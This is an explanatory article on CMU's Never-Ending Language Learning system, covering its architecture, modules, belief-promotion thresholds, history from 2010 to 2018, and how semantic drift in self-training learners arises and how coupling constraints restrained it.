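# Never-Ending Language Learning (NELL): how a system taught itself to read the web, and what it shows about self-improvement within fixed bounds

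## What was NELL, and what was it built to do?

Never-Ending Language Learning (NELL) was a computer program that collected facts from web pages around the clock from January 2010 until about 2018. Tom Mitchell, who headed the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, led the team that wrote it. NELL stored each fact as a short structured statement, with a confidence score and a record of where the evidence came from. The team called these statements beliefs and their collection the knowledge base. NELL used its beliefs to retrain the methods that had extracted them, then ran the retrained methods over the web again.

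For example, NELL learned that the football player Peyton Manning plays for the Indianapolis Colts, according to Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010), which cited The New York Times. NELL had already classified Manning as a football player and the Colts as a football team, and it connected the two through patterns in web text. It could then use beliefs like this one as training examples. Sentences that mention a known player and his team show which wordings tend to link players with teams, such as "X plays for Y", and NELL could look for the same wordings around other names. It could also use such beliefs as premises. *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) lists a rule that NELL had learned from its own knowledge base: if an athlete plays for a team, and the team plays a certain sport, then the athlete plays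 that sport, with probability 0.93. Given Manning's team and the team's sport, NELL could infer Manning's sport without finding a page that stated it.

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes two tasks that NELL had to perform every day. The reading task was to extract more facts from web text and add them to the knowledge base, and the learning task was to read better than the day before. Reading better meant being able to return to yesterday's pages and extract more facts, more accurately. This condition matters because a program whose reading never improved could still collect more facts by moving on to new pages. Several of NELL's programs (modules) proposed facts from different kinds of evidence, and another program, the Knowledge Integrator, decided which proposals to accept.

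Carlson and colleagues saw NELL as a case study in lifelong learning and as a way to advance natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They also hoped to build the world's largest structured knowledge base, which other AI projects could draw on. Mitchell talked mostly about learning. In Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a 2010 news article, he complained that the learning programs of the day analysed one data set and produced an answer, and then people turned them off. Human learning, by contrast, goes on for years, and each thing learned makes the next easier.

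Very few programs had tried to work that way. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) mentions Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, which invented concepts and then built further concepts out of them. Eurisko never ran for a sustained period, because Lenat concluded that it would soon reach a plateau. NELL was built to find out what happens when such a program is left running.

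### What NELL started with

The team started NELL with an ontology, a list of the categories and relations it could hold beliefs about. A category is a class of things that noun phrases name, such as city or beverage. A relation is a link between members of two categories, such as athletePlaysForTeam. Both are called predicates. The ontology also recorded how predicates constrain one another. For example, every beverage is a food, no beverage is a city, and only an athlete can fill the first position in athletePlaysForTeam.

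For each predicate, people supplied about a dozen seed examples, such as "baseball" and "soccer" for the category sport. In the 2010 version, the team also gave each relation five wrong pairs, mostly made by shuffling the correct ones, and gave each category five ready-made text patterns.

NELL read a collection of 500 million English web pages from 2009, called ClueWeb09. Carlson and colleagues cut it into about two billion sentences for the module that learned text patterns. In 2017 the team added a second collection, from 2012, which brought the total to 1.233 billion pages. Google also let NELL make 100,000 search queries a day to look things up on the live web. People helped from time to time. In the earliest version they only approved or rejected the inference rules that NELL proposed, and later they also marked wrong beliefs.

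Most machine learning in 2010 was supervised learning, in which people label examples with the right answers and a program fits a function that reproduces those answers. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. Labelling takes human time, and NELL had very few labelled examples. Its 2010 ontology contained 178 predicates with 10 to 15 seeds each, which gave it about 1,800 to 2,700 correct examples and half a billion unlabelled pages. NELL therefore used semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one.

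NELL learned by bootstrapping. It trained on a few labelled examples, used the result to label more data, and trained again on those labels. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated this with cities. The system starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino, and searches the web for phrases that often surround them, such as "mayor of X". It then searches for other words that follow "mayor of" and finds San Francisco, which it treats as a known city and uses to find more phrases. No person labelled San Francisco as a city, and a mistaken label would have entered the next round of training in the same way.

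### The bet on repetition

Before NELL started, Mitchell (2009) argued in *Populating the Semantic Web by Macro-Reading Internet Text* that reading hundreds of millions of documents at once is much easier than reading one. This was the project's central premise. A program that reads a single document has to work out the meaning of each sentence, and sentences are ambiguous. In "Mary caught the butterfly with the spots", the spots belong to the butterfly, but in "Mary caught the butterfly with the net", the net is what Mary used to catch it. A reader has to know something about butterflies and nets to tell the difference, because grammar alone is not enough. A program that reads many documents, he reasoned, can concentrate on facts that many of them state and combine the evidence from all of them.

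Mitchell called these approaches macro-reading and micro-reading in *Never-Ending Learning for Deep Understanding of Natural Language* (2017), Carnegie Mellon University's final report to two of the project's funders. Macro-reading is shallow. A macro-reader may look only at the few words on either side of a noun phrase to decide what kind of thing it refers to. Micro-reading is a full analysis of what one sentence means.

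His example was the founding of Microsoft. A sentence in which "Gates, Microsoft's founder" announces that he will step down as chief executive mentions the founding only in passing, and a program needs fairly careful analysis to extract it. Many other pages state the same fact, some in wording that a simple pattern can match. A macro-reader can therefore miss the difficult sentence and still find the fact. It can also tolerate some misreadings, because an accidental match will tend to produce a wrong pair of names only once or twice, while a true pair should recur in different wordings on different pages.

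In 2009, Mitchell reported experiments that had extracted tens of thousands of facts, at roughly 90% accuracy, from 200 million unlabelled pages and a handful of labelled examples. The results made macro-reading look practical, but they did not show how well the method would work over years of retraining on its own output.

NELL also accepted what the web often repeated and made no explicit attempt to judge whether a source was trustworthy, so it could accept a popular falsehood as easily as a popular truth. Repetition is also a poor guide to when a fact is true, because a page from 2009 still names the president of 2009 when a program reads it years later. In *Language Learning Computer*, Mitchell (2014) gave "Obama is president of the US" as a typical belief. By the 2017 report his example had become Trump, and he counted working out when a fact holds among the most difficult problems in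 large-scale machine reading.

### A definition of never-ending learning

In his 2009 keynote, Mitchell also described learning algorithms designed to become more accurate when the ontology is more complex. Although additional categories may introduce more errors, they also provide more ways to catch them, because the answers to different questions have to be consistent with each other. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues later built this idea into a general definition.

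They define a never-ending learning problem as a pair

$$\mathcal{L} = (L, C),$$

where $L$ is a set of learning tasks and $C$ is a set of coupling constraints between them. Each learning task is a triple $\langle T_i, P_i, E_i \rangle$:

- $T_i$ is the performance task, the job itself. It consists of a set of possible inputs $X_i$ and a set of possible outputs $Y_i$, and the learner has to find a good function $f_i : X_i \to Y_i$.
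- $P_i$ is the performance metric. It gives every such function a score, and the best function $f_i^*$ is the one with the highest score.
- $E_i$ is the experience, meaning the data from which the program learns.

A coupling constraint is a rule that links two or more learned functions, so that the output of one limits what another may return. Formally, it is a pair $\langle \phi_k, V_k \rangle$, where $V_k$ lists the tasks the rule connects and $\phi_k$ is a function that scores how well the current solutions to those tasks satisfy the rule.

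For example, one of NELL's tasks is to decide whether a noun phrase names a city. Another is to decide whether a pair of noun phrases satisfies the relation zooInCity, meaning that the first names a zoo in the city that the second names. The metric for both tasks is accuracy. The experience consists of the seed examples, labels that people contributed later, unlabelled web text, and NELL's own current beliefs.

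The ontology's constraint is that the second member of any zooInCity pair must be a city. Suppose the zooInCity function accepts the pair (Bronx Zoo, Saturday) because it has processed too many sentences about weekend visits, but the city function rejects "Saturday". The two answers cannot both be right, so NELL has detected a problem without anyone labelling either phrase. NELL treated most of its constraints as soft, which means it penalized violations rather than ruling them out.

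A never-ending learner produces a sequence of solutions to all its tasks, and over time these should score better on the metrics $P_i$ and satisfy the constraints $C$ more fully. NELL could check for itself whether its functions agreed with one another, but it couldn't compute their accuracy on most inputs because it had the right answers for only a tiny fraction of them.

Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues also say that the learner should acquire many kinds of knowledge over years, mostly from experience it gathers itself, and use what it has learned to help it learn more. It should be able to add new tasks and constraints of its own so that it does not plateau. By their count, NELL had over 4,100 learning tasks, linked by more than a million constraints.

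"Self-improvement" in a system like this can mean improvement in its stored knowledge, its skill at the task, or its method of learning. NELL's knowledge grew when it added the belief that Manning plays for the Colts. Its skill grew when it learned a new wording that links players with teams, because it could then extract facts from sentences it would previously have passed over. The method of learning is the procedure for getting from beliefs to wordings, which covers what evidence the program looks at, how it trains, and when it accepts a result. Knowledge and skill can improve for years while the method stays exactly as its programmers wrote it. NELL's knowledge and skill were closely tied because the knowledge base determined the state of the whole program. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues could therefore recreate the reader of an earlier year by retraining NELL on that year's knowledge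 base. People designed most of the method, although NELL could add some rules and relations to what they had given it.

### From January 2010 to the last traces

Mitchell's 2017 slides, *Never Ending Language Learning*, give NELL's starting date as 12 January 2010. Mitchell and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (Andrew Carlson, Justin Betteridge, Bryan Kisiel and Burr Settles) wrote the first paper on NELL with Estevam Hruschka of the Federal University of São Carlos in Brazil. By 2018 the list of authors had grown to 26. The US defence research agency DARPA and Google paid for much of the early work, and the Brazilian research agency CNPq gave further support. Yahoo contributed a fellowship and the use of a computing cluster. Later funders included the US National Science Foundation and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

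History of Information, a website that preserves the project's own overview page from October 2010, records that NELL ran for about six months without human supervision. In June 2010 the team began to review its beliefs every few weeks. People also kept enlarging the ontology, and with it the number of functions that NELL had to learn:

| | Categories | Relations | Learned functions | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
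| First paper, after 67 days | 123 | 55 | 531 | 242,453 |
| October 2010 | 210 | 280 | 1,470 | about 440,000 |
| 2018 paper (beliefs as of July 2017) | 293 | 461 | over 4,100 | about 117 million, of which 3.81 million high-confidence |

The jump in the last column is partly due to a change in what the team counted. The 117 million include every candidate fact that NELL had on record, however weak the evidence. For each of the 242,453 beliefs in the first paper, either one module had assigned more than 90% confidence or several modules had proposed the same fact. The high-confidence beliefs of 2017 met nearly the same standard, so they make the fairer comparison, and by that measure the knowledge base grew about sixteenfold. By then NELL had completed 1,064 iterations. In each iteration, the modules propose facts, the Knowledge Integrator updates the knowledge base, and the modules retrain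 on it.

In October 2017 the final report to DARPA and the Air Force still described NELL as operating. The team last replied on the project's public mailing list, *NELL* on Google Groups, in August 2018, and the newest facts on the project's home page are from that September. In December a user asked on the list where to download NELL's inference rules and got no reply. On 20 February 2019 another user asked about an outage, and on 6 March a third wrote that the server had been down for some time, but neither got a reply.

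The team is not known to have said why NELL stopped. It kept running for more than a year after the contract behind the final report ended in April 2017, and in that report Mitchell wrote that DARPA had just agreed to fund a new project that would include NELL. So lack of money, though an obvious guess, may not be the reason.

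## How did NELL turn web pages into beliefs, and beliefs into better reading?

NELL completed 66 iterations in its first 67 days, or about one a day. By July 2017 the average over its whole life had risen to roughly two and a half days. Carlson and colleagues describe what happened in each iteration of the 2010 prototype:

1. Each module takes the current knowledge base, together with web text or live web pages, and looks for new facts.
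2. It proposes each fact as a candidate, with a probability and a summary of the evidence.
3. The Knowledge Integrator examines the candidates from all the modules and promotes those with the strongest support. Promotion turns a candidate into a belief.
4. The modules retrain on the enlarged knowledge base, and the next iteration begins.

The modules communicated only through the shared knowledge base, much as the parts of early speech recognition programs posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard." If the module that read sentences found a new city, the other modules could train on that city only after the Integrator had promoted it.

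The team chose the prototype's four modules to make different kinds of mistakes. When two programs err independently, the chance that both make the same error is the product of their separate chances. If each makes that error one time in ten, both make it one time in a hundred.

### Text patterns

The Coupled Pattern Learner (CPL) read ordinary sentences using patterns, which were short strings of words with one gap for a noun phrase, such as "mayor of X", or two gaps for a relation. It learned "cup of aromatic X" for beverages, "hearts full of X" for emotions, "op-ed page of X" for newspapers, and "X ranks second in Y" for teams and their leagues.

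Carlson's doctoral thesis, *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning* (2010), divides CPL's work into four steps: extract, filter, rank and promote. In the extraction step, CPL collects the noun phrases that fill the gaps in its recently promoted patterns. In the first iteration it has only ready-made patterns, such as "cities such as X". For each predicate, it keeps the 1,000 candidates that occur with the most patterns. It also collects the words around known members of a category as candidate patterns.

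CPL recognized noun phrases by a fixed procedure. Separate software labelled each word with its part of speech, and CPL accepted sequences of adjectives and nouns that ended in a noun. The ontology recorded whether a category contained proper or common nouns. A proper noun had to contain a capital letter, though not necessarily at the start, so "iPod" qualified.

The filtering step removes candidates that seem to belong to other categories. CPL counts how often a candidate occurs with patterns for the category, and how often it occurs with patterns for categories that cannot overlap with that category. The first count must be at least τ times the second. Suppose "Jordan" occurs 200 times with patterns for countries and 30 times with patterns for athletes. With τ = 3 it needs 90 country occurrences and passes, but with τ = 10 it needs 300 and fails. Carlson used 3 in his early experiments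 and 10 in the prototype, and says he never formally studied which value was best. A simpler rule that rejected any candidate with a conflicting occurrence would have removed nearly every ambiguous name, along with many good candidates that web text occasionally misuses.

CPL then ranks the surviving candidates. It ranks noun phrases by the number of promoted patterns they occur with, and it ranks patterns by an estimate of their precision:

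$$\text{Precision}(p) = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \text{count}(i, p)}{\text{count}(p)}$$

Here $I$ is the set of promoted members of the category, $\text{count}(i, p)$ is the number of times member $i$ occurs with pattern $p$, and $\text{count}(p)$ is the number of times the pattern occurs with anything.

Suppose "mayor of X" occurs 1,000 times, and in 400 cases X is a city NELL already knows. The pattern scores 0.4, even if the other 600 are cities too, because the formula counts every unfamiliar phrase as a mistake. When NELL later adds some of those cities to its knowledge base, the score rises although the text is the same. A pattern that ranked too low in one iteration can therefore rank high enough in a later one, and it may then extract cities that no earlier pattern could.

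In the version Carlson describes, CPL promoted at most five new patterns per predicate in each iteration, and only patterns that occurred with at least two promoted members. CPL also promoted noun phrases when it ran alone, but inside NELL it passed them to the Integrator as candidates.

All this depends on counting, and searching two billion sentences for every count would have been slow, so the team prepared tables in advance of how often each noun phrase occurred with each pattern. CPL went through the tables twice per iteration. With an earlier collection of 200 million pages, one pass took about 15 minutes.

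### Lists and tables

Many web pages present information in lists and tables, which may contain no sentences for CPL to match. These pages usually repeat the same HTML around each item because a program generated them from a template. If NELL could recover the template from the items it already knew, it could use the template to extract the rest. Programmers call such a template a wrapper. NELL's module for finding wrappers, Coupled SEAL (CSEAL), built on SEAL, an existing program by Richard Wang and William Cohen.

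Carlson gives an example using US states. The program starts with six: Illinois, California, West Virginia, Hawaii, Alaska and Florida. It sends all six names to a search engine in one query, since a page that mentions every one of them probably lists other states too. The top result is a House of Representatives page that lists members by state. In the page's source code, each of the six names repeatedly appears after the end of a link and a comma, and before another comma. The program extracts everything on the page that fits this pattern, which yields all 50 states.

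The wrapper also extracts Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands, which are US territories. It works correctly, but the page covers a broader category than the one NELL is trying to fill. CSEAL can catch this if NELL already has Guam in a category that excludes states. It then discards the wrapper, because one known non-member makes the whole list suspect. NELL also loses the 50 correct states on that page, but it can find those on other pages.

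In the prototype, CSEAL issued five queries for each category and ten for each relation, using a different sample of beliefs each time, and fetched 50 pages per query. Wrappers for relations include a third string between the two items. For example, CSEAL learned a wrapper for one site's list of books, where the word "by" appeared between each title and its author. On another site, it learned to extract birds from menu options.

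A wrapper works only on the page it came from, so CSEAL improved less directly than CPL did. As the knowledge base grew, CSEAL had more names to put in its queries, which led it to new pages, and more known non-members to help it reject lists that were too broad.

Carlson had good reason to expect CPL and CSEAL to make different errors. CPL sometimes cuts a name short, taking only "Journal" from "publications such as the Journal of Artificial Intelligence". It can also wrongly propose pollution as a city from a sentence about "problems that affect cities, such as pollution". CSEAL tends not to cut names short, because its wrapper marks where each one begins and ends. But if the wrapper is only the standard code for a list item, CSEAL may extract every list item on the page, whatever it is about.

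### The form of the phrase

The Coupled Morphological Classifier (CMC) classified noun phrases by their words, capitalization, prefixes, suffixes and parts of speech, rather than by the surrounding text. For each category, it trained a logistic regression model, which gives every feature a positive or negative weight. To classify a phrase, the model adds the weights of the features that are present and converts the sum $s$ into the probability that the phrase belongs to the category, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$.

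Carlson and colleagues list some of the weights. For the category mountain, "peak" as the last word has a weight of 1.791, which on its own would give a probability of about 0.86. The word "mountain" has a weight of 1.093 at the end of a phrase and −0.875 at the beginning, which fits phrases like "Brokeback Mountain" and "mountain bike". For art movements, CMC learned a positive weight for the ending "-ism". It also learned small negative weights for phrases that begin with "budd" or "journ", because Buddhism and journalism have the same ending but are not art movements.

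The team limited CMC to predicates with at least 100 promoted members in the knowledge base, and to candidates that other modules had already proposed. In each iteration, it could support up to 30 of these candidates per predicate, provided it gave each a probability of at least 0.75. Its main use was to provide a second check on what CPL and CSEAL had found.

The fourth module, the Rule Learner, ran after every ten iterations and searched the knowledge base for if-then rules (Horn clauses). For example, if an athlete plays for a team and the team plays in a league, then the athlete plays in that league. These rules let NELL infer facts it had not read.

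### How a candidate became a belief

The Integrator needed a probability for each candidate. For CPL's candidates, the team used a simple formula:

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{\,c}$$

where $c$ is the number of promoted patterns that extract the candidate. One pattern gives 0.5, and each additional pattern halves the remaining doubt. Two patterns give 0.75, three give 0.875 and four give 0.9375. The Integrator promoted a candidate on the evidence of a single module only if its probability was above 0.9. Three patterns were therefore too few, and a fourth was enough. CSEAL used the same formula, with $c$ as the number of wrappers that had survived its filter.

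Carlson and colleagues call these probabilities heuristic. The formula gives every promoted pattern the same weight, although some are far more reliable than others. It also treats the patterns as independent evidence. If "cities such as X" leads CPL to misread a sentence, a similar pattern may well cause the same mistake, yet four such patterns would still produce a probability of 0.9375.

The Integrator could promote candidates with lower probabilities if more than one module proposed them. For example, it could promote a noun phrase that CPL had found with one pattern and CSEAL with one wrapper, even though each module gave it a probability of only 0.5. This seems inconsistent with the formula, under which two pieces of evidence at 0.5 combine to 0.75, because the Integrator rejected candidates with 0.875 from three text patterns. The reasoning was that different modules make different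 errors, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between patterns in the same module. CMC's approval could also serve as the second source for a candidate that rested on one text pattern.

The Integrator also checked every candidate against the ontology. It did not promote a phrase to a category if the phrase already belonged to a mutually exclusive one. It promoted a pair of phrases to a relation only if both were at least candidates for the right categories and neither was already a believed member of a category that excluded the right one. For example, a pair could enter athletePlaysForTeam before NELL believed that the first name was an athlete, as long as some module had proposed that it was. The Integrator could promote at most 250 new members per predicate in each iteration, a cap NELL rarely reached.

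In the prototype, promoted beliefs were permanent and categories could not overlap, so the order of discovery mattered. If NELL promoted "Jordan" as an athlete before it had enough evidence that Jordan was a country, the Integrator would reject "Jordan" as a country from then on, however many patterns supported it. Later versions could delete beliefs whose confidence had fallen. In the system that Mitchell and colleagues describe, the modules propose deletions as well as additions, and the Integrator records each recommendation before it assigns a final confidence.

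The team allowed promotion on the evidence of one module because requiring two had limited coverage. An earlier program in Carlson's thesis, the Meta-Bootstrap Learner, promoted only what CPL and CSEAL both extracted. It learned 9,463 facts, an estimated 92% of them correct, but for many relations only one of the two modules found much, so the program promoted nothing. The prototype's first 22 iterations yielded 88,502 facts, an estimated 90% of them correct. This isn't a clean comparison, since the earlier program ran for only ten iterations with an ontology about half the size, but the new rules clearly let NELL collect far more facts without much initial loss of precision.

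CPL and CSEAL each supplied, on their own, about a fifth of the 242,453 beliefs in the first paper (48,786 and 51,987). The Rule Learner alone supplied 1,914 and CMC alone 423. The other 57% had support from more than one module.

NELL did not learn these thresholds. Carlson and colleagues describe the Integrator's strategy as "hard-coded", and NELL had no procedure for checking whether 0.9 was a good choice or for changing it.

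### The likeness to expectation-maximization

Carlson and colleagues compare NELL's loop to expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. In NELL's case, the missing data are the right answers. NELL could use a list of phrases that name cities to work out which patterns are reliable, or use reliable patterns to work out which phrases name cities, but it starts with very little information about either.

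EM deals with this by alternating between two steps. In the E step, it uses the current model to estimate the probability of every missing answer. In the M step, it refits the model to those estimates. The improved model then gives better estimates in the next E step. In NELL, the E step corresponds to the part of each iteration where the modules propose facts and the Integrator updates the knowledge base, and the M step corresponds to the retraining.

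The most obvious difference is scale. Full EM would have to estimate a probability for every possible fact in each round, and Mitchell and colleagues put the number of possible relational facts at about $10^{17}$. Fifteen million noun phrases, for example, form about $2.25 \times 10^{14}$ ordered pairs, and each pair could in principle satisfy any of NELL's 461 relations, which gives roughly that total. Even the 117 million beliefs that NELL had on record in 2017, most of them weak candidates, are only about a billionth of that number.

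NELL considered only the facts in which it had the most confidence, and each module could propose only a limited number per predicate in each iteration. In slides for a talk at the University of Washington, Mitchell (2010) described this as working with a growing subset of the possible facts, which is the knowledge base. When a fact was missing from the knowledge base, it was nearly always because NELL had never considered it, not because NELL had rejected it as false.

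Unlike EM, the prototype also could not take back a belief once it had promoted it. In EM, a phrase with a 0.6 probability of being a city counts as 0.6 of a city in the M step, and the next E step can lower the probability to 0.2. The prototype instead used its promoted beliefs as ordinary training examples. Later versions were closer to EM because they could revise or delete beliefs. The retraining also only partly resembled an M step. Mitchell notes that the modules that learned from context accumulated patterns, whereas EM refits all of a model's parameters each time.

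NELL also took a shortcut with its constraints. When one belief changed, the Integrator considered only the beliefs that a constraint linked to it directly. For example, if NELL accepts a new belief that a company has offices in a certain place, the Integrator checks that the place is at least plausibly a city. In that iteration, it does not use the new belief as further evidence that the place is a city, or reconsider other beliefs that depend on whether it is one. Such effects could still spread far, but only one link at a time over many iterations. Mitchell and colleagues hoped to upgrade the Integrator with a method by Jay Pujara and others that evaluates many linked beliefs together, which they thought would work better.

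These shortcuts made the computation possible, but with them NELL lost standard EM's mathematical guarantee that no round will make the model fit the observed data worse. NELL's modules use different training methods and don't share a single model of the data, so there is no one measure of fit that each iteration must preserve or improve. The comparison with EM explains why NELL's loop might be expected to work, but it does not prove that the loop leads to better beliefs.

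### Modules added later

By 2018, NELL was learning at least five separate functions for each category, up from three in the prototype. It still used CPL, SEAL and CMC, and the team had added three modules that drew on other kinds of evidence.

CPL started with patterns and collected whatever fit them, while OpenEval started with a particular claim and looked for evidence about it. The final report from Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of whether aspirin has gastrointestinal bleeding as a side effect. OpenEval took a few known drugs and side effects from the knowledge base as correct examples, searched the web for text about them, and trained itself on the spot to recognize how pages express the relation. It then evaluated the claim by searching for text about it. Its answers became more accurate when it had more time. The project also let NELL read on demand. If someone asked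 for a fact missing from the knowledge base, NELL could look for it right away.

The Never Ending Image Learner (NEIL) classified a noun phrase by the images that a search engine returned for it. This only made sense for categories whose members have a recognizable appearance, so NELL did not use it for music genres, for example. NEIL had its own training procedure, whereas the text modules all trained on NELL's beliefs.

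The third addition, Learned Embeddings (LE), represented phrases and categories as lists of numbers, or vectors. Such vectors are called embeddings, and a program adjusts them during training until their positions reflect how the things they stand for are related. LE also learned a square table of numbers, a matrix, for each relation. To judge whether relation $r$ holds between $x$ and $y$, it calculated

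$$S(x, r, y) = v_x^{\top} M_r\, v_y = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} (v_x)_j \,(M_r)_{jk}\, (v_y)_k$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the vectors for $x$ and $y$, each with $d$ numbers, and $M_r$ is the $d \times d$ matrix for the relation. The result is a single number, which NELL used as LE's confidence in the fact.

The matrix determines which combinations of features affect the score. Suppose $d = 2$ and the matrix for "plays for" has a 1 in the first row, second column and zeros elsewhere. The score is then the first number in $v_x$ multiplied by the second number in $v_y$. If a player has the vector (3, 0) and a team has (0, 2), the claim that the player plays for the team scores 3 × 2 = 6. The claim that the team plays for the player scores 0 × 0 = 0. The score should depend on the order of the vectors in this way, because players play for teams and not the reverse.

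LE treated membership of a category as another relation, with its own matrix. To build the vector for a noun phrase, it averaged the vectors of the words and then appended the vector of the main noun. In "Buff-throated Warbler", "Warbler" is therefore included both in the average and separately, which is useful because the main noun is usually the best clue to what kind of thing the phrase names. The word vectors came from earlier work by other researchers, and LE adjusted them during training.

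In every iteration, LE trained on the high-confidence beliefs in the current knowledge base. It paired each belief with a false example, made by replacing the belief's second item so that the result was not in the knowledge base, and adjusted its numbers to score the belief above the false example. This produced false examples without asking people for them, but some could have been true facts that NELL had not found yet.

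LE's first choice among the 293 categories was correct for 88% of new noun phrases, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Its vectors also reflected some real ambiguities. Items found in kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms formed fairly separate groups, with "brush" and "shoe" near the boundary between bedroom and bathroom. LE was less accurate on other relations, such as who founded which company. The team suspected that this was partly because NELL had fewer examples of them and partly because the method suited categories better.

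The NELL prototype's beliefs were about strings of characters, so it could not distinguish between things that shared a name. Later versions stored the phrase "bank" separately from the company and the landform, and recorded that the phrase could refer to either. They also had to recognize when two phrases referred to the same thing, so NELL trained two classifiers for each category. One compared spelling, which is enough to connect "NYC" with "New York City" but not with "Big Apple". The other compared beliefs. If two city names have the same mayor, they probably refer to the same city, but a shared country is weak evidence because a country can have many cities. NELL learned for each category which kinds of shared facts were good evidence.

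### Everything NELL had learned was in its knowledge base

No matter how many modules the team added, NELL's state at any time was still "fully determined by its KB" (knowledge base), according to Mitchell and colleagues. NEIL, which was trained separately, seems to be a partial exception.

The modules that read text could therefore improve only when NELL's beliefs changed, unless people changed the programs or gave them more text. A correct new belief could help CPL recognize a good pattern, give CSEAL another name to search for, and adjust the weights in CMC. A wrong belief entered the same training data and could affect all three. When people marked a belief as wrong, they also changed what the modules would learn in the next iteration.

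## Why does a learner that trains on its own output drift, and how did coupling restrain it?

Wrong labels had spread through bootstrapping programs for years before NELL started, but bootstrapping could also work very well. David Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) described an early success, a program that decides which meaning an ambiguous word has in a given sentence. For "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory, Yarowsky had 7,538 examples and no labels. He chose one clue word for each meaning, "life" and "manufacturing", and used them to label 82 examples as living plants and 106 as factories, which left 98% unlabelled.

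The program trained on the 188 labelled examples. It learned that "animal" nearby suggests a living plant, while "equipment" or "employee" suggests a factory. It used the new clues to label more examples, kept the labels with high enough confidence, and trained again. Across twelve ambiguous words, it chose the right meaning 96.5% of the time on average. A program trained on hand-labelled examples scored 96.1%. Unlike that program, the bootstrapped one also used the fact that a word nearly always keeps the same meaning throughout a document. Without that evidence, it scored 95.5%.

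Yarowsky's program could also remove labels it had assigned. An example stayed in the training set only while the probability of its label remained above a threshold. If later examples showed that the clue behind a label was unreliable, the example went back to the unlabelled pool. Yarowsky still warned that a strong clue could become "entrenched" for the wrong meaning. To prevent this, he occasionally widened the stretch of text the program looked at and varied the threshold at random.

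The task itself probably helped too. Every example of "plant" had one of two known meanings, so evidence for one was also evidence against the other. A program that collects the names of cities or companies starts with a few members of an open-ended category, and the task gives it no opposing category or other sign of where the category ends.

### How a list of places came to include "head"

Riloff and Jones (1999), in *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping*, tried this harder task. In one experiment, they gave a program 1,500 news articles about terrorism, mostly from Latin America, and ten seed words for locations, such as "Bolivia", "city" and "region". In each round, the program chose the best text pattern it had not yet used and added everything the pattern extracted to the list of locations. It then scored the remaining patterns against the longer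 list. The score was

$$\text{score} = \frac{F}{N} \log_2 F$$

where $N$ is the number of different phrases that the pattern extracts and $F$ is the number that match the list. The fraction rewards reliable patterns, and the logarithm rewards patterns that find many members.

In the fifth round, the program chose "shot in X". This pattern extracted twelve phrases, five of which matched the list, so it scored 5/12 × log₂ 5, or about 0.97. The other seven were two real places and the words "head", "back", "left side", "air" and "clash". News reports use the same wording for where a shooting happened and where the bullet hit.

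One of the five matches was Soyapango, a town the program itself had added two rounds earlier. Without it, the pattern would have scored only 0.67, so a correct addition had helped a bad pattern. Riloff and Jones wrote that "a few bad entries can quickly infect the dictionary". Once "head" and "back" were on the list, any pattern that extracted body parts would score higher in the next round.

The contents of a learned category can gradually change as wrong labels produce more wrong labels. James Curran, Tara Murphy and Bernhard Scholz named this problem semantic drift in 2007. Later that year, Murphy and Curran's *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* described two ways it can start. The program may add a term that usually means something else, or a pattern that extracts too many kinds of things. A list of women's first names can drift into flowers once it includes Iris and Rose,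 because both names bring in patterns that people use for flowers. Both names belong on the list, so checking it for wrong entries at that point would not reveal the problem.

Riloff and Jones tried to stop the spread by discarding most of what the program learned. After each run of several rounds, they kept only the five phrases that the largest number of different patterns had extracted. They then restarted the program from the seeds and the phrases they had kept so far. They repeated this 50 times for each of five categories and counted how many phrases on the growing list were correct. Subtracting the earlier counts from the later ones gives the accuracy of the new phrases in each group of ten runs:

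| | Runs 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies (web pages) | 78% | 82% | 42% | 28% | 21% |
| Job titles (web pages) | 71% | 82% | 46% | 30% | 12% |
| Locations (web pages) | 92% | 84% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Weapons (news) | 70% | 74% | 34% | 32% | 46% |
| Locations (news) | 64% | 68% | 68% | 54% | 62% |

The full list of companies was still 46% correct after the last run, but only about one in five of the newest additions was a company. Drift may not explain the whole decline. The program tried to add five phrases in every run, and a collection of 4,160 web pages contains a limited number of job titles. Once the good candidates ran out, the program would have added worse ones even if every phrase already on its list had been correct. The accuracy of the locations from news articles hardly declined, so the same procedure could be fairly stable for one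 category and fail for another.

### A toy model of error feedback

A small model helps to separate mistakes that a learner would make anyway from mistakes that come from its earlier ones. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $E$ be the share of errors already in the knowledge base, and suppose that each new batch of beliefs has the error rate

$$b + kE.$$

Here $b$ is the error rate the learner would have with a perfectly clean knowledge base, and $k$ measures how strongly old errors produce new ones. If the knowledge base holds $N$ beliefs and the learner adds a batch of $n$, the share of errors changes by

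$$\Delta E = \frac{n}{N+n}\,\bigl[\,b-(1-k)E\,\bigr].$$

The share rises while the expression in square brackets is positive and falls while it is negative. For $k$ below 1, it therefore settles where the expression is zero:

$$E^{*} = \frac{b}{1-k}.$$

With $b = 0.05$, the share of errors settles at 10% if $k = 0.5$ and at 50% if $k = 0.9$, and it reaches 100% if $k = 0.95$. If $k$ is 1 or more, the share rises toward 100% however small $b$ is, because each new batch is worse than the knowledge base that produced it.

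Early error rates reveal little about how far a learner will drift. Suppose the knowledge base starts without errors and doubles with every batch. After three doublings, 5.8% of it is wrong if $k = 0.5$ and 7.1% if $k = 0.9$. A team that checked a sample of beliefs at this point could easily miss the difference, although the share of errors will eventually approach 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. After ten doublings, the shares are 9.4% and 20%.

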